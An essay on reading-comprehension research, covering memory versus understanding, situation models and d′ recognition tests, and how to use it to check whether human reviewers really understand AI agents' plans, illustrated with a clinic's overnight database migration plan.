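# Telling recall from understanding when testing a reviewer of an AI plan

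## What a reader can take away from a plan

Psychologists who study reading comprehension distinguish memory for a text from understanding of the situation it describes, since a reader can have a lot of one and very little of the other. The distinction matters when someone has to approve a written plan before it takes effect. AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions to complete a task, now routinely draft such plans, and a reviewer reads each plan and decides whether the agent may carry it out.

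Suppose that a clinic wants to move its booking database from an old server to a new one without closing its booking site. An agent proposes to do the work overnight:

- 22:00: start a sync that copies each new booking from the old server to the new.
- 22:05: copy the existing records, skipping any already there.
- 01:30: compare record counts.
- 02:00: point the booking site at the new server.
- 02:05: stop the sync.
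- 06:00: delete the old database.

Two people at the clinic read this plan. Marta can recite all six steps with their times. Joel has forgotten whether the count comparison comes at 01:00 or 01:30, but he can explain what would happen if the new server misbehaved and somebody pointed the site back at the old one at 04:00. Every booking that patients had made since 02:00 would disappear from the site, because those bookings went only to the new server. The sync copied in the other direction, and it stopped at 02:05 anyway, so the old server never received them. Receptionists would see free slots that patients believe they have booked. When asked the same question, Marta correctly replies that the plan has no step at 04:00.

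### Surface code, textbase and situation model

The linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch gave the distinction between recall and understanding its standard form in 1983. Their book *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension* describes three levels at which a reader can represent a text.

The surface code is memory for the exact words and sentence forms. According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually keep it only for the clause they have just read. Richter and Singer (2017) contrast its rapid decay with situation models, which last longer.

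The textbase is memory for the statements in a text, whatever their wording. Theorists write these statements as propositions, units of meaning that consist of a relation and the things it relates, such as COPY (sync, new booking, old server, new server). The textbase also includes a few small inferences needed to connect the sentences. In "skipping any already there", for example, the reader has to infer that "there" means the new server. *Comprehension*, a survey chapter by Kintsch and Rawson, also places the gist of a text in the textbase. The overall topic and the way the parts fall under it (here, a copying phase, a check, a switch and a clean-up) are part of what the text expresses.

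The situation model is a mental model of what the text is about. The reader builds it from the text's statements and their own knowledge, and it supports conclusions the text doesn't state. Its links differ from those in a textbase, a contrast that Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, trace to a 1978 paper by Kintsch and van Dijk. Statements in a textbase connect through a shared term or a joining word such as "because", while facts in a situation model connect when one makes another possible, likely or certain. For example, nothing in the wording links "point the booking site at the new server" to "delete the old database", but the switch can't be undone after the deletion.

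A review by Arthur Graesser, Millis and Zwaan lists two further levels, the communication context and the genre of the text. They matter less when the reviewer already knows the plan's author and purpose.

Kintsch's best-known illustration, from his 1994 article *Text Comprehension, Memory, and Learning*, consists of two sentences about a baby with a septal defect. In the first, the baby's blood cannot get rid of enough carbon dioxide through the lungs; in the second, the blood therefore looks purple. A reader who knows nothing about the heart can remember both sentences, and can even answer "Why does the blood look purple?" by repeating the first, without understanding why. A septal defect is a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. In Kintsch's example, dark blood returning from the body passes through the hole and circulates again without going through the lungs. A reader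 who supplies this explanation, which is not in the two sentences, can also conclude that closing the hole surgically should restore the blood's normal colour, which a reader could not work out by repeating the text.

Kintsch and Rawson make the same point with a passage about the valves of the heart. They accept that a reader who forms a correct textbase but never brings in the layout of the heart's chambers might reproduce the passage by rote, and could also report correctly that it was about valves. So a good summary is weak evidence of understanding, and this applies to Marta, who could summarise the clinic's plan very well.

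Here are the three levels for two steps of that plan.

| Level | 22:00, start the sync | 02:00, switch the site |
|---|---|---|
| Surface code | The phrase was "copies each new booking", and not "replicates every new appointment" | The verb was "point", and not "redirect" |
| Textbase | A sync starts at 22:00; it copies new bookings; the copying runs from the old server to the new | From 02:00 the booking site uses the new server |
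| Situation model | A booking made on the old server reaches both machines; a booking made on the new server stays there | The old server's records start to go out of date; the longer the clinic waits, the more bookings it strands by switching back |

Anyone who reads English can get the textbase row from the plan. For the last row, the reader must also know or work out that a one-way copy doesn't carry back changes made at the receiving end. This is more or less common knowledge. Marta very probably knows it but did not use it while reading.

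### How statements and knowledge combine

Kintsch (1988), in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*, introduced the construction-integration model, which describes how readers use their knowledge to understand a text. In the first phase, construction, the reader turns the words into propositions, and each proposition calls up associated knowledge, relevant or not. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, calls this activation promiscuous. For example, "Point the booking site at the new server" might bring to mind web addresses, patients who book late at night, and a finger. In the second phase, integration, items that go together strengthen one another, and items that do not fit the wider context lose strength. What remains is the reader's representation of the text.

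In simulations this is simple arithmetic. Every item has an activation value *a*, and every pair of items has a link of some strength *w*, which may be negative. On each pass the new value of item *i* is

*a*ᵢ(new) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ⱼ(old),

after which the program rescales all the values, here so that the largest is 1, and repeats until they stop changing. Take a toy network with invented numbers and four items in it. Two are statements from the plan: the sync copies from the old server to the new, and the site uses the new server from 02:00. One is a conclusion, that bookings made after 02:00 never reach the old server. The last is a stray association, that people point with a finger. The two statements start at 1 and the other items at 0. Each item has a link of 1 to itself. Links of 1 also join the statements to each other and to the conclusion. The finger has a link of 1 to the statement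 about the site, and a link of −1 to the conclusion, because the two depend on rival senses of "point".

After one pass, the finger is at 0.5 and the other three items are at 1. After five passes, the finger is at about 0.07 and the others are all above 0.9. Further passes take the finger to zero and the rest to 1. The network had no rule that fingers are irrelevant to databases. The finger association lost out because one item in the network supported it and one opposed it, whereas both statements supported the conclusion about bookings.

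Integration can only strengthen what construction has already put into the network. If the idea of stranded bookings never enters the network, integration works on only the plan's two statements and still produces a good textbase. This is Marta's position in the model's terms, and a reviewer can end up there in at least three ordinary ways.

One way a reader can fail to understand a plan is by not holding the right two facts in mind together. Kintsch and Rawson write that if two concepts are never in working memory at the same time during reading, the reader forms no new association between them, and short-term memory, on which working memory partly relies, has room for only about four chunks. The direction of the sync is in the plan's first line and the switch is in its fourth. In a plan of sixty lines, the gap could be much wider.

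Readers tend to infer causes more readily than they predict effects. When they read a sentence about gathering clouds and then one about a downpour, they conclude that the clouds brought the rain. When they read only about the clouds, they do not necessarily predict rain, although Kintsch and Rawson cite experiments in which readers did make such predictions under the right conditions. Approving a plan mostly requires prediction, so the reviewer has to make inferences that ordinary readers often do not.

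When material is familiar, readers draw on what they know automatically. Most people who read that a turtle sat on a log and that a fish swam under it picture the turtle above the fish without reasoning it out. A clinic manager reading about servers may have no such picture. Kintsch and Rawson hold that in less familiar domains readers have to make a deliberate effort to retrieve what they know, and that without that effort the text remains inert, unconnected to anything they could use it with.

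Frank and colleagues object that the model is still mainly a theory of the textbase, because most of the network's structure comes from the text, with a few items of general knowledge added. Kintsch himself called the combination an "enriched textbase" in 1988. Frank and colleagues prefer to represent a story entirely in terms of which events in a small artificial world make which others likely. Their objection has some force for plans, since Joel seems to simulate the night in his head and keep track of which server holds what, and a web of linked statements captures rather little of that. Both sides agree, though, that conclusions about the situation depend on knowledge that the text does not contain, which is the point that matters for testing reviewers.

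Kintsch and Rawson use "levels" as a convenient word for three kinds of information, and are careful not to claim that readers store these in separate places. The toy network fits this, since it contains both the statements from the plan and the conclusion about bookings.

This causes problems for anyone who writes test questions. Joel may forget when the sync stops and still work out that it must be after 02:00, because a sync that stopped earlier would miss the last bookings made on the old server. He would then get a memory question right, or nearly right, by understanding. Understanding also depends on memory. If he had forgotten that the site moved at 02:00, he could not say what would be lost by returning to the old server at 04:00. Experimenters have nevertheless found ways to measure the levels separately, mostly by choosing test items on which the levels would lead to different answers.

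### Why the question arises for AI plans

Someone who writes a plan usually has a mental model of the situation first and writes the text from it. The reviewer of an agent's plan gets only the text and must build a mental model from that, often quickly and many times a day.

It is hard to tell how well people understand a plan from what they report. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115. The interviewees' understanding tended to stop at what they could observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and almost half said they understood the agents' behaviour only partially or not at all. In contrast, 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The gap does not show that either group was wrong, since the survey offered fixed options and the interviews were open. Both groups were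 also volunteers, and the questions covered agents' behaviour and individual permission requests rather than whole plans. Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a topic.

There is a further difficulty with self-ratings, which a more careful survey would not remove. Marta and Joel could both say in all honesty that they understand the clinic's plan. Marta means that she knows what is in it. To tell them apart, somebody has to put questions to them, and four types are useful:

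- A recall question has an answer that appears in the plan, such as the time at which the sync stops.
- An inference question is about this same plan, but its answer does not appear there and follows only when the reviewer combines the plan with relevant knowledge, as with the question of which server holds a booking that a patient made at 02:30.
- A transfer question requires the reviewer to apply what the plan taught them to a changed or new problem, such as moving a pharmacy's stock list while staff go on editing it.
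- An anomaly question presents a plan that may contain a planted error, for instance a sync that stops at 01:55 while the site is still on the old server, and the reviewer has to decide whether, and where, it goes wrong.

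## How experiments separated memory from understanding

In the 1980s psychologists found a way to test the three levels separately. People read a text, then see a series of sentences and decide whether each one appeared in the text word for word. Some of the sentences are originals, and the experimenter has changed the others by a little or a lot. The changes a reader fails to notice show what kind of memory the reader is using.

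### Four versions of one sentence

*Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual* (Schmalhofer and Glavanov, 1986) used a text fairly similar to a plan, a 742-word introduction to the programming language LISP. Part of it explained which strings of characters count as a legal "atom", a basic unit of data in LISP. One original test sentence was "PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number." The paraphrase ended "which ends with a numeral". A meaning-changed version ended "which begins with a letter", which is true of PSY100 but is not the point the text made about it. The situation-violating version, "PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot", is false because LISP atoms cannot contain dots.

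Here is the same treatment for one line of the clinic's plan.

| Version | Test sentence | Same wording as the plan? | Same statement as the plan? | True if the plan goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Point the booking site at the new server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Direct the booking site to the new server | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning-changed | After 02:00, new bookings go only to the new server | No | No | Yes |
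| Situation-violating | After 02:00, new bookings go to both servers | No | No | No |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single respect. The original and the paraphrase make the same statement, so a reader who accepts the original more often must be relying on the wording. The paraphrase and the meaning-changed sentence both fit the situation, but only the paraphrase restates something in the plan, so accepting it more often is evidence of a textbase. The plan states neither the meaning-changed sentence nor the situation-violating one, so a reader who accepts the meaning-changed sentence more often must be relying on a model of the situation.

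Accepting the meaning-changed sentence is technically a mistake, because the reader has to say whether those exact words appeared. But the mistake can be a sign of understanding. Joel, who has worked out where the bookings go, might well believe he had read the sentence.

This test can't show whether Marta understands the plan, because she knows its six lines by heart. She would correctly reject both of the bottom sentences, and since her responses to the two would not differ, she would get no credit for a situation model. Someone who knew the lines by heart and also understood them perfectly would get the same result. The method needs a text long enough that people forget some of it, and the clinic's plan is too short. One way round this is to ask people whether each sentence is true instead of whether it appeared. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) report in a footnote to *Sentence Memory*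 that Schmalhofer found the same pattern of responses either way.

### Turning yes-rates into d′

Raw percentages would be misleading because some people say yes to almost anything. Experimenters therefore use d′ (d-prime), which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, corrected for their tendency to say yes.

The reasoning behind it starts from an assumption about how people make these judgements. Every test sentence gives the reader some sense of familiarity, and the reader says yes when that sense passes a personal cutoff. Familiarity varies from sentence to sentence along a bell curve. Originals have one such curve and paraphrases another, with the same spread but possibly a different centre. d′ is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. To calculate it, the experimenter converts each yes-rate into a position on the bell curve, written *z*, and subtracts:

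d′ = *z*(yes-rate for one kind of sentence) − *z*(yes-rate for the other kind).

A yes-rate of 0.50 converts to a *z* of 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.16 to about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. In an invented example, readers accept 80% of originals, 65% of paraphrases, 45% of meaning-changed sentences and 20% of situation-violating ones.

| Kind of sentence | Yes-rate | *z* | d′ against the next row | Level |
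|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.46 | Surface code |
| Paraphrase | 0.65 | 0.385 | 0.51 | Textbase |
| Meaning-changed | 0.45 | −0.126 | 0.72 | Situation model |
| Situation-violating | 0.20 | −0.842 | | |

If the same readers say yes more readily, lowering their cutoff by half a standard deviation, their yes-rates rise to about 0.91, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.37. Their memory and the three d′ values stay the same, but the percentage gaps change from 15, 20 and 25 points to 10, 17 and 28. Someone who looked only at percentages would conclude that these readers had lost some memory for the wording and gained some understanding.

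d′ is a rough measure for any one person. If a reader sees five sentences of a kind and accepts all five, the yes-rate is 1 and *z* is infinite, so the experimenter has to substitute something like 0.9. One more sentence, or one lapse of attention, can then move the result a long way. The experiments below average over dozens of readers.

### Reading to summarise and reading to use

Schmalhofer and Glavanov recruited students who knew no LISP. They told half to expect a test on writing a summary, and the other half to expect a test on writing and checking LISP expressions. In the first experiment, the summary group spent longer on the text (407 seconds on average, against 326). They spent the most time per word on the introduction, the outline and the closing summary, while the programming group spent the most on the paragraphs that defined LISP's terms. In the second experiment, 64 new students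 studied for nine minutes and then judged the altered sentences.

| Group | Original | Paraphrase | Meaning-changed | Situation-violating | d′ surface code | d′ textbase | d′ situation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to summarise | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.489 | 0.165 | −0.10 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Expected to program | 0.760 | 0.636 | 0.564 | 0.161 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

(The d′ values won't match a calculation from the yes-rates in the table, which would give the summary group 0.95 for the situation model. Schmalhofer and Glavanov worked out d′ for each reader and then took the average.)

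Neither group did better overall, but people who expected to summarise remembered more of what the text stated, and people who expected to program had an advantage in judging whether a statement was correct LISP. A reviewer who reads a plan to tell a colleague what it contains is in much the same position as the summary group. Such a reviewer may still understand some of the plan, since the situation model value was the highest of the summary group's three.

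Schmalhofer and Glavanov were surprised that the programming group remembered exact wording, and suspected that some sentences were still fresh in people's minds. They repeated the experiment with another 64 students, who worked on an unrelated text for 15 minutes before the test. This time they found no reliable memory for wording in either group, and concluded that it was very weak or gone. "Very weak" seems the safer conclusion, because the summary group still accepted 80% of originals and 65% of paraphrases when given the most time to decide. The difference between the groups' profiles also became less certain, and was only marginally significant (p < 0.1) when they analysed both experiments together. The evidence that readers hold separable kinds of information is stronger than the evidence that instructions shift the balance between them.

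The repeat experiment also measured speed by having readers respond every two seconds while they considered each sentence. In the curves Schmalhofer and Glavanov fitted to the readers' accuracy, knowledge of the situation began to help about 0.7 seconds after the sentence appeared, and memory for what the text stated only after about 1.8 seconds. So even when a question is plainly about content, such as whether the plan compares record counts before it switches the site, a hurried reviewer may say yes because any sensible plan would, without remembering whether this one does.

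*Distinct Characteristics of Verbatim, Propositional and Situational Representations in Text Comprehension* (Schmalhofer, 1984), a short early report on the same research, adds an experiment on background knowledge. People with and without programming experience studied the LISP text, and all of them remembered its meaning better than its wording. Only those with programming experience also gained general knowledge of LISP from it.

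### Carpet, rug, painting or vase

In *Surface Forms, Textbases, and Situation Models*, C. R. Fletcher and Susan Chrysler (1990) removed the tendency to say yes by making people choose between two words. Frank and colleagues, who find this compelling evidence for three levels of representation, describe one of the stories. A man buys a Persian carpet (which the story also calls a rug), a painting, a necklace, a vase and a statue, and a reader can put them in order of price. After ten such stories, people saw a sentence from each with the last word missing and chose between two words to complete it. One such sentence said that the wife was angry to learn that the necklace cost more than another item, whose name was left out.

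If the choice was "carpet" or "rug", only memory for the wording could help. If it was "carpet" or "painting", the two answers made different statements, but both were true in the story because the necklace cost more than either. If it was "carpet" or "vase", the wrong answer was also false, because the vase cost more than the necklace. People did better than chance with carpet and rug, better still with carpet and painting, and best with carpet and vase. As in the LISP experiments, each choice adds one more kind of information, so the improvement from one choice to the next isolates a level, while the score on any single choice doesn't.

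### What is left after four days

Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues analysed an experiment by their co-author Susan Zimny that followed the levels over time. Zimny wrote 18 short texts about routine events such as a trip to the cinema. Separate groups took the recognition test immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days or after four days. Besides originals and paraphrases, the test contained inferences that readers could reliably draw from the text, new sentences that suited the context, and new sentences unrelated to it. None of the sentences contradicted the story, so the situation model score here is the gap between inferences and new sentences that suited the context, a different comparison from the LISP one.

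After four days, readers said yes on much weaker evidence than at the start, a shift in cutoff that d′ corrects for. After Zimny made this correction, memory for the wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for what the text stated was strong at first and declined, but was still above zero on the fourth day. The situation model score stayed high throughout.

Understanding can fade too. Kintsch and colleagues warn in a footnote that the rates of forgetting depend on the task and the material, and that other experiments have found both lasting memory for wording and forgetting of the situation. The texts also followed familiar scripts, which Zimny chose because she needed to know what mental model readers would build. A reader who already knows how a trip to the cinema goes has little to forget. A clinic manager's understanding of which server holds which bookings could fade much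 faster.

The same paper applies the integration arithmetic to two sentences about a man named Nick, who decides to go to the movies and looks at a newspaper. The program adds each test sentence to the network and counts how much activation flows into it. The original gets 347 units, a paraphrase 300, "Nick wanted to see a film" 256, "Nick bought the newspaper" 228, and "Nick went swimming" 153. To imitate forgetting, Kintsch and colleagues weakened the links between words most and those between statements less, and left the links of the situation model unchanged. The resulting curves follow Zimny's data closely, but this is less impressive than it looks because they had put the pattern of forgetting in by hand. They concede that it isn't obvious whether the theory or their design decisions produced the fit.

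Their remarks on inferences are more useful to question writers. "Nick wore pants" follows from the story with more certainty than "Nick bought the newspaper", but in the model it would do no better than the sentence about swimming, and they expect real readers to treat it the same way. How certain an inference is doesn't determine whether a reader who has understood the text will have it in mind.

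### Experts and novices

A second experiment in the 1990 paper comes closest to Marta and Joel's problem. Schmalhofer, Boschert and Kuhn had 39 people study short texts about the programming language LISP. About half had never programmed. The others knew Pascal but not LISP, so they could use their general idea of what a function is when reading about an unfamiliar one. Everyone then judged whether sentences were true.

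On sentences taken straight from the text, such as "The function FIRST is used to extract the first S-term", the two groups performed alike, reaching 93% and 94% correct. They differed on correct inferences, such as "A single S-term is produced by the function FIRST". Novices tended to accept an inference at first but became less likely to accept it as they had more time to think. The Pascal programmers improved slowly and ended higher than the novices. Kintsch and colleagues suggest that the novices were judging by how much a sentence resembled the text, while the programmers were checking it against a model of the function, which takes longer.

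The programmers would have looked no better than the novices on a test of only what the text stated. The evidence that they differed on inferences is modest, because the groups' overall averages did not differ reliably and the result depends on the two curves having different shapes (p < 0.05) in a sample of 39.

### Same sentence, different picture

In the experiments so far, memory and understanding differ by degrees. Other experiments have raised one while the other fell or stayed the same. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) describe an early one in their review, by John Bransford, J. Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks (1972). People heard either that three turtles rested on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them, or that the turtles rested beside the log while a fish swam beneath them. The experimenters later changed "them" to "it", so that the fish swam beneath the log. People who had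 heard "on" often thought they had heard the altered sentence before, while people who had heard "beside" rarely did.

The change in wording was the same for both groups, but it changed the scene described only for the group whose sentence put the turtles beside the log. When the turtles were on the log, a fish beneath them was also beneath the log. Radvansky, Gerard and colleagues (1990), in *Younger and Older Adults' Use of Mental Models*, later used a similar control in a test of two age groups, in which both kinds of altered sentence were equally close to the original in wording.

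Walter Perrig and Walter Kintsch (1985) moved from single sentences to a description of an imaginary town. Some readers got driving directions through the town, and others got a survey, as if from a map. Readers recalled the driving directions better, but their judgements about the layout depended on whether the question took the same point of view as the text. In contrast, Taylor and Tversky (1992), in *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, found in four experiments that readers answered inference questions equally quickly and accurately from either perspective. The same readers were faster and more accurate on questions that repeated the text. Both pairs of researchers distinguish memory of the text from a mental model of the place. Taylor and Tversky conclude that people check repeated statements against the first and inferences against the second.

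### When a clearer text leaves people understanding less

In 1987 Suzanne Mannes and Walter Kintsch had students study an outline of background facts before reading an article on the industrial uses of microbes. Some students got an outline that followed the order of the article, and others got the same facts in a different order. Students with the matching outline did better on memory tests on the article, but those with the mismatched outline did better at judging inferences and at difficult problems that required them to use the material, presumably because they had to work to fit the outline and the article together.

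Agents often put a summary at the top of a plan, in the same order as the steps, like the matching outline. A summary organised by server, showing what each one holds at each hour, might help a reviewer understand the plan better but recall less of it, although that is a guess from one experiment with students.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* They gave school students different versions of a text about heart disease. To make a text more explicit, they replaced pronouns with nouns, linked new concepts to familiar ones, repeated terms to connect sentences, and added headings and topic statements. Readers of the less explicit version had to make those connections themselves. Before the reading, the researchers tested the students and grouped them by how much they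 already knew. Here are their scores on the problem-solving questions.

| Readers | Gappy text | Fully explicit text |
|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge | 17% | 30% |
| High knowledge | 61% | 46% |

Students who knew little did much better when the text spelled everything out, while students who knew a lot did worse. McNamara and colleagues argue that knowledgeable readers of a badly written text have to work out the unstated relations themselves, which builds their situation model. This extra work helped mainly on inference questions, problem-solving questions and a sorting task. Free recall and questions about stated facts mostly reflected a more superficial grasp of the text.

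In the sorting task, readers group key words from the text in whatever way makes sense to them, and experimenters check how closely the groups match the structure of the subject. For the clinic's plan, each card could show one of the six steps. Marta might put "start the sync" with "stop the sync" because they share a word. Joel might put "point the booking site at the new server" with "delete the old database" because both make it harder to go back. An advantage of this task is that no question hints at the answer. But it is harder to score, because several groupings of the six cards are defensible, and someone has to decide in advance which of them indicate understanding.

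Other researchers have found parts of the pattern more often than the whole. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) reports that McNamara's own experiments produced three different results on measures of the situation model. In some cases the explicitness of the text made no difference, in others only knowledgeable readers were affected and did better with gaps, and in others the two groups moved in opposite directions, as in the table above. Long and colleagues then tested readers on plot summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. Fans who read a less explicit version said that they vividly remembered 90% of the sentences, compared with 61% for fans who read a more explicit one. For people who knew little about the series, the figures were 54% and 53%. The test therefore repeated the benefit to knowledgeable readers but not the harm to the others. However,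 it tested memory rather than problem solving, and even the less explicit summaries were fairly easy to follow.

Voss and Silfies (1996), in *Learning from History Text*, found that how much people learned from a history text depended on their reading skill when the text spelled out the causes of events, and on their prior knowledge when it did not. Reading skill may also limit who benefits from gaps in a text. In a later experiment with 143 college students, gaps helped only knowledgeable students who were less skilled readers, while knowledgeable students who read well did better with the explicit version.

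### Why readers don't notice the gap

People can't always tell when they have only a textbase, so a reviewer may not know to say so or to read the plan again. Kintsch remarks that a reader who has understood a text at the level of the textbase can feel that they have understood it, and that this feeling can hide an incomplete situation model. This could easily happen with the clinic's plan. Each line makes sense and the lines fit together, so nothing puzzles Marta. Her picture of the night leaves out the stranded bookings, and she has no sense that anything is missing.

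Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein (1982) called this the "illusion of knowing", meaning the belief that one has understood when one hasn't. They put contradictions into short texts and found that many readers who missed a contradiction still rated their understanding of the text as high.

Psychologists have since repeatedly measured how well people's ratings of their own understanding predict their test results. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko (2007) reviewed this work and reported that, in studies from their own laboratory, the average correlation between a person's ratings of different texts and their scores on those texts was about 0.27. A correlation of 0 would mean that the ratings were no guide at all, and 1 that they ranked the texts perfectly, so the ratings were a weak guide. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson (2003) found that readers who summarised each text after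 a delay, before rating it, judged their understanding considerably more accurately than readers who summarised immediately. The delay probably helps because the wording has faded by then, and what the reader can still write comes from the more lasting levels, which are also the ones that matter in a test of understanding.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) found a similar overconfidence in people who had not been given a text to read. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing out a full explanation of how some of these devices worked, people rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller for knowledge of facts, and people were about right on how well they knew the plots of films and procedures such as how to bake biscuits.

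A plan is partly like a recipe and partly like a device. A reviewer may judge quite accurately how well they know its steps, but one would expect the illusion of understanding with the servers and the sync underneath, which work like a device. Marta's honest claim to understand the plan would then be about its steps.

Other researchers have also found this drop in ratings. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that explaining how a political policy works lowered people's ratings of their own understanding and made their views less extreme. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments with larger samples, the ratings fell again, but people's views did not become more moderate. This suggests that having to explain what happens to a booking made at 02:30 might well make Marta less confident, but would not necessarily make her better at judging the plan.

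### Very smooth plans

AI agents can produce fluent, well-organised plans of any length, but McNamara's results don't show that this fluency makes all reviewers passive. In the heart-disease study, students who knew little about the heart nearly doubled their scores when the text was explicit. The paper's conclusion better describes the students who already knew a lot. In a line quoted by Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022), McNamara and colleagues write that overly explicit writing annoys its audience and keeps them from processing it actively.

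So there is some reason to worry that an expert reviewing a fully spelled-out plan may agree with each sentence and never do the checking that a rougher plan would have forced. The size of this effect in reviewers is unknown, because the experiments tested students trying to learn from school texts or stories, and the effect was unreliable even there.

The results do not support making plans vague on purpose. A gap helps only a reader who knows enough to fill it, and the same reviewer may know a lot about the clinic's appointments and almost nothing about databases, so a gap could help them in one line of the plan but not in the next. Even with the explicit text, low-knowledge students scored only 30% on the problem-solving questions, so clear writing did not make up for missing knowledge.

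McNamara and colleagues varied whether the text stated the connections between its ideas, which is different from how smoothly it reads. A plan can be polished and confident and still leave out the connection that matters, as the clinic's plan does with the stranded bookings. This combination may be the worst one for a reader like Marta, because the text is easy enough to make her feel she understands it but leaves the important inference to her.

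Editing Research suggests that writers can make readers of educational texts work harder by using fewer connecting words, such as "therefore", or by asking questions that require readers to connect two ideas from the text. For plans, questions are clearly better, because they can make an expert think without removing explanation that another reviewer needs. But the questions have to be updated when the plan changes. If the agent added a line saying that bookings made after 02:00 exist only on the new server, Marta would remember it as well as she remembers the other six. "Where is a booking made at 02:30?" would then be a recall question, and her answer would no longer show whether she understood the plan.

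## Deciding what the reviewer must be able to work out

The question writer needs a record of what follows from the plan and how much of that the plan already states, so that the questions match the plan. A plan map is a written list of a plan's steps, with what each step depends on, what it assumes and what happens if it fails. The question writer makes the map first, then takes both the questions and the correct answers from it.

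### Why not start from the plan's sentences?

Going through the plan line by line is easier, but it produces only recall questions, such as "When does the sync stop?" Each line holds one step, and most of what a reviewer has to work out is how the steps are connected. These links can easily outnumber the steps. Fletcher, Arthur and Skeate count 17 states and events in one simple story, and 23 causal and enabling relations among them.

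Line-by-line questions also favour the kind of knowledge that readers pick up first. In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) treated computer programs as texts and asked what programmers learn from reading them. She distinguished four things to know about any set of instructions, using a recipe for spaghetti carbonara as an example. A cook can know what the steps are for, what order they come in, what happens to each ingredient (half the cheese goes to the table and half into the egg mixture), and which conditions call for an action, such as when to heat the bowl.

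Eighty professional programmers studied 15-line programs for a total of four and a half minutes each. They answered questions on all four and on single operations.

| Kind of question | Programmers' errors | A similar question about the clinic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 15% | Does the copy skip records already on the new server? |
| Order of steps | 21% | Is the sync still running when the site moves? |
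| Flow of data | 28% | Can a booking made at 02:30 reach the old server? |
| State at a given moment | 30% | At 05:00, does either server hold every booking? |
| Purpose | 34% | Can patients go on booking all night? |

The exact ranking differed between the two programming languages she tested. Forty of the programmers then studied a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in a building. After 45 minutes they still did best on the order of steps. But after up to 30 minutes of modifying the program, they did best on the flow of data and the program's purpose, and worse than before on the order of steps.

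Pennington suggests that programmers first build a model of the program's steps and only later a model of what the steps achieve, which in this case concerns cables and the room they take up. She links the second model to the situation model, though she calls her explanation speculative. A reviewer who reads a plan once and approves it has done nothing like the modification task, so questions about the order of steps would probably make them look better prepared than they are. The map therefore has to cover the steps, their purposes and what happens to the bookings.

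### Making the map

It helps to start by listing the steps, with a beginning and an end for each. Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment in which Glenberg and Langston (1992) had people read about four-step procedures whose two middle steps happened at the same time. When pictures showed the overlap, readers connected both middle steps equally to the steps before and after. When pictures showed the steps one after another, as the sentences did, readers remembered a simple sequence. The clinic's sync runs for four hours and five minutes, and the copy, the comparison and the switch all happen during it, but it takes up only two lines of the plan and looks like two brief events.

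Next, write down what each step needs and what it changes. Computer programs that construct plans have to have this information. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, describes an action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If *S* is the set of facts that hold before a step, then afterwards the set is

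(*S* − facts the step makes false) ∪ facts the step makes true.

The precondition for the 02:00 switch is that the new server holds every current booking. The switch makes it true that the site writes to the new server and false that it writes to the old one. The facts that become false need particular care, because a plan usually describes what a step does and seldom what it ends.

Research on stories offers a checklist for finding these facts. Zwaan, Langston and Graesser's event-indexing model, set out in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995), holds that readers connect events by time, place, cause, goal and character. For a plan, the map-maker can ask when a step runs, on which machine, what makes it possible, what it is for, and who or what is acting. Place deserves extra attention because Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) saw no strong evidence that readers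 track locations unprompted, although they can when asked. A server is only loosely a place, but a reviewer could easily lose track of which one holds a given booking.

The next task is to mark which step protects which. In planning research, a causal link joins two steps when one makes true something that the other needs, and a threat is any step that could undo this in between. In the clinic's plan, the threat is that patients keep booking while the copy runs. The sync protects the copy against this, so it has to start first. If the copy started at 22:00 and the sync at 22:05, the copy might already have read the relevant part of the list when a booking came in at 22:03, and the booking would never reach the new server. The sync also has to keep running after the switch, as Joel worked out, to catch the last bookings on the old server.

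To check whether a link is real, you can use a test that the psychologist Tom Trabasso and his colleagues used to draw causal networks of stories. In the version that *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts* (Fletcher and Bloom, 1988) describes, event A causes event B if B would not have happened without A in the circumstances of the text. In one of the paper's stories, a farmer wants a stubborn donkey to go into his barn. He drops a stone on his cat's tail, the angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the frightened donkey jumps into the barn. If he had not dropped the stone, none of the later events would have happened.

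The test shows that, as the plan is written, the clinic's comparison of counts doesn't affect the switch, even though it comes first. If the agent skipped the comparison, the site would still move at 02:00 and every later step would go ahead in the same way, because the plan has no instruction for what to do when the counts differ.

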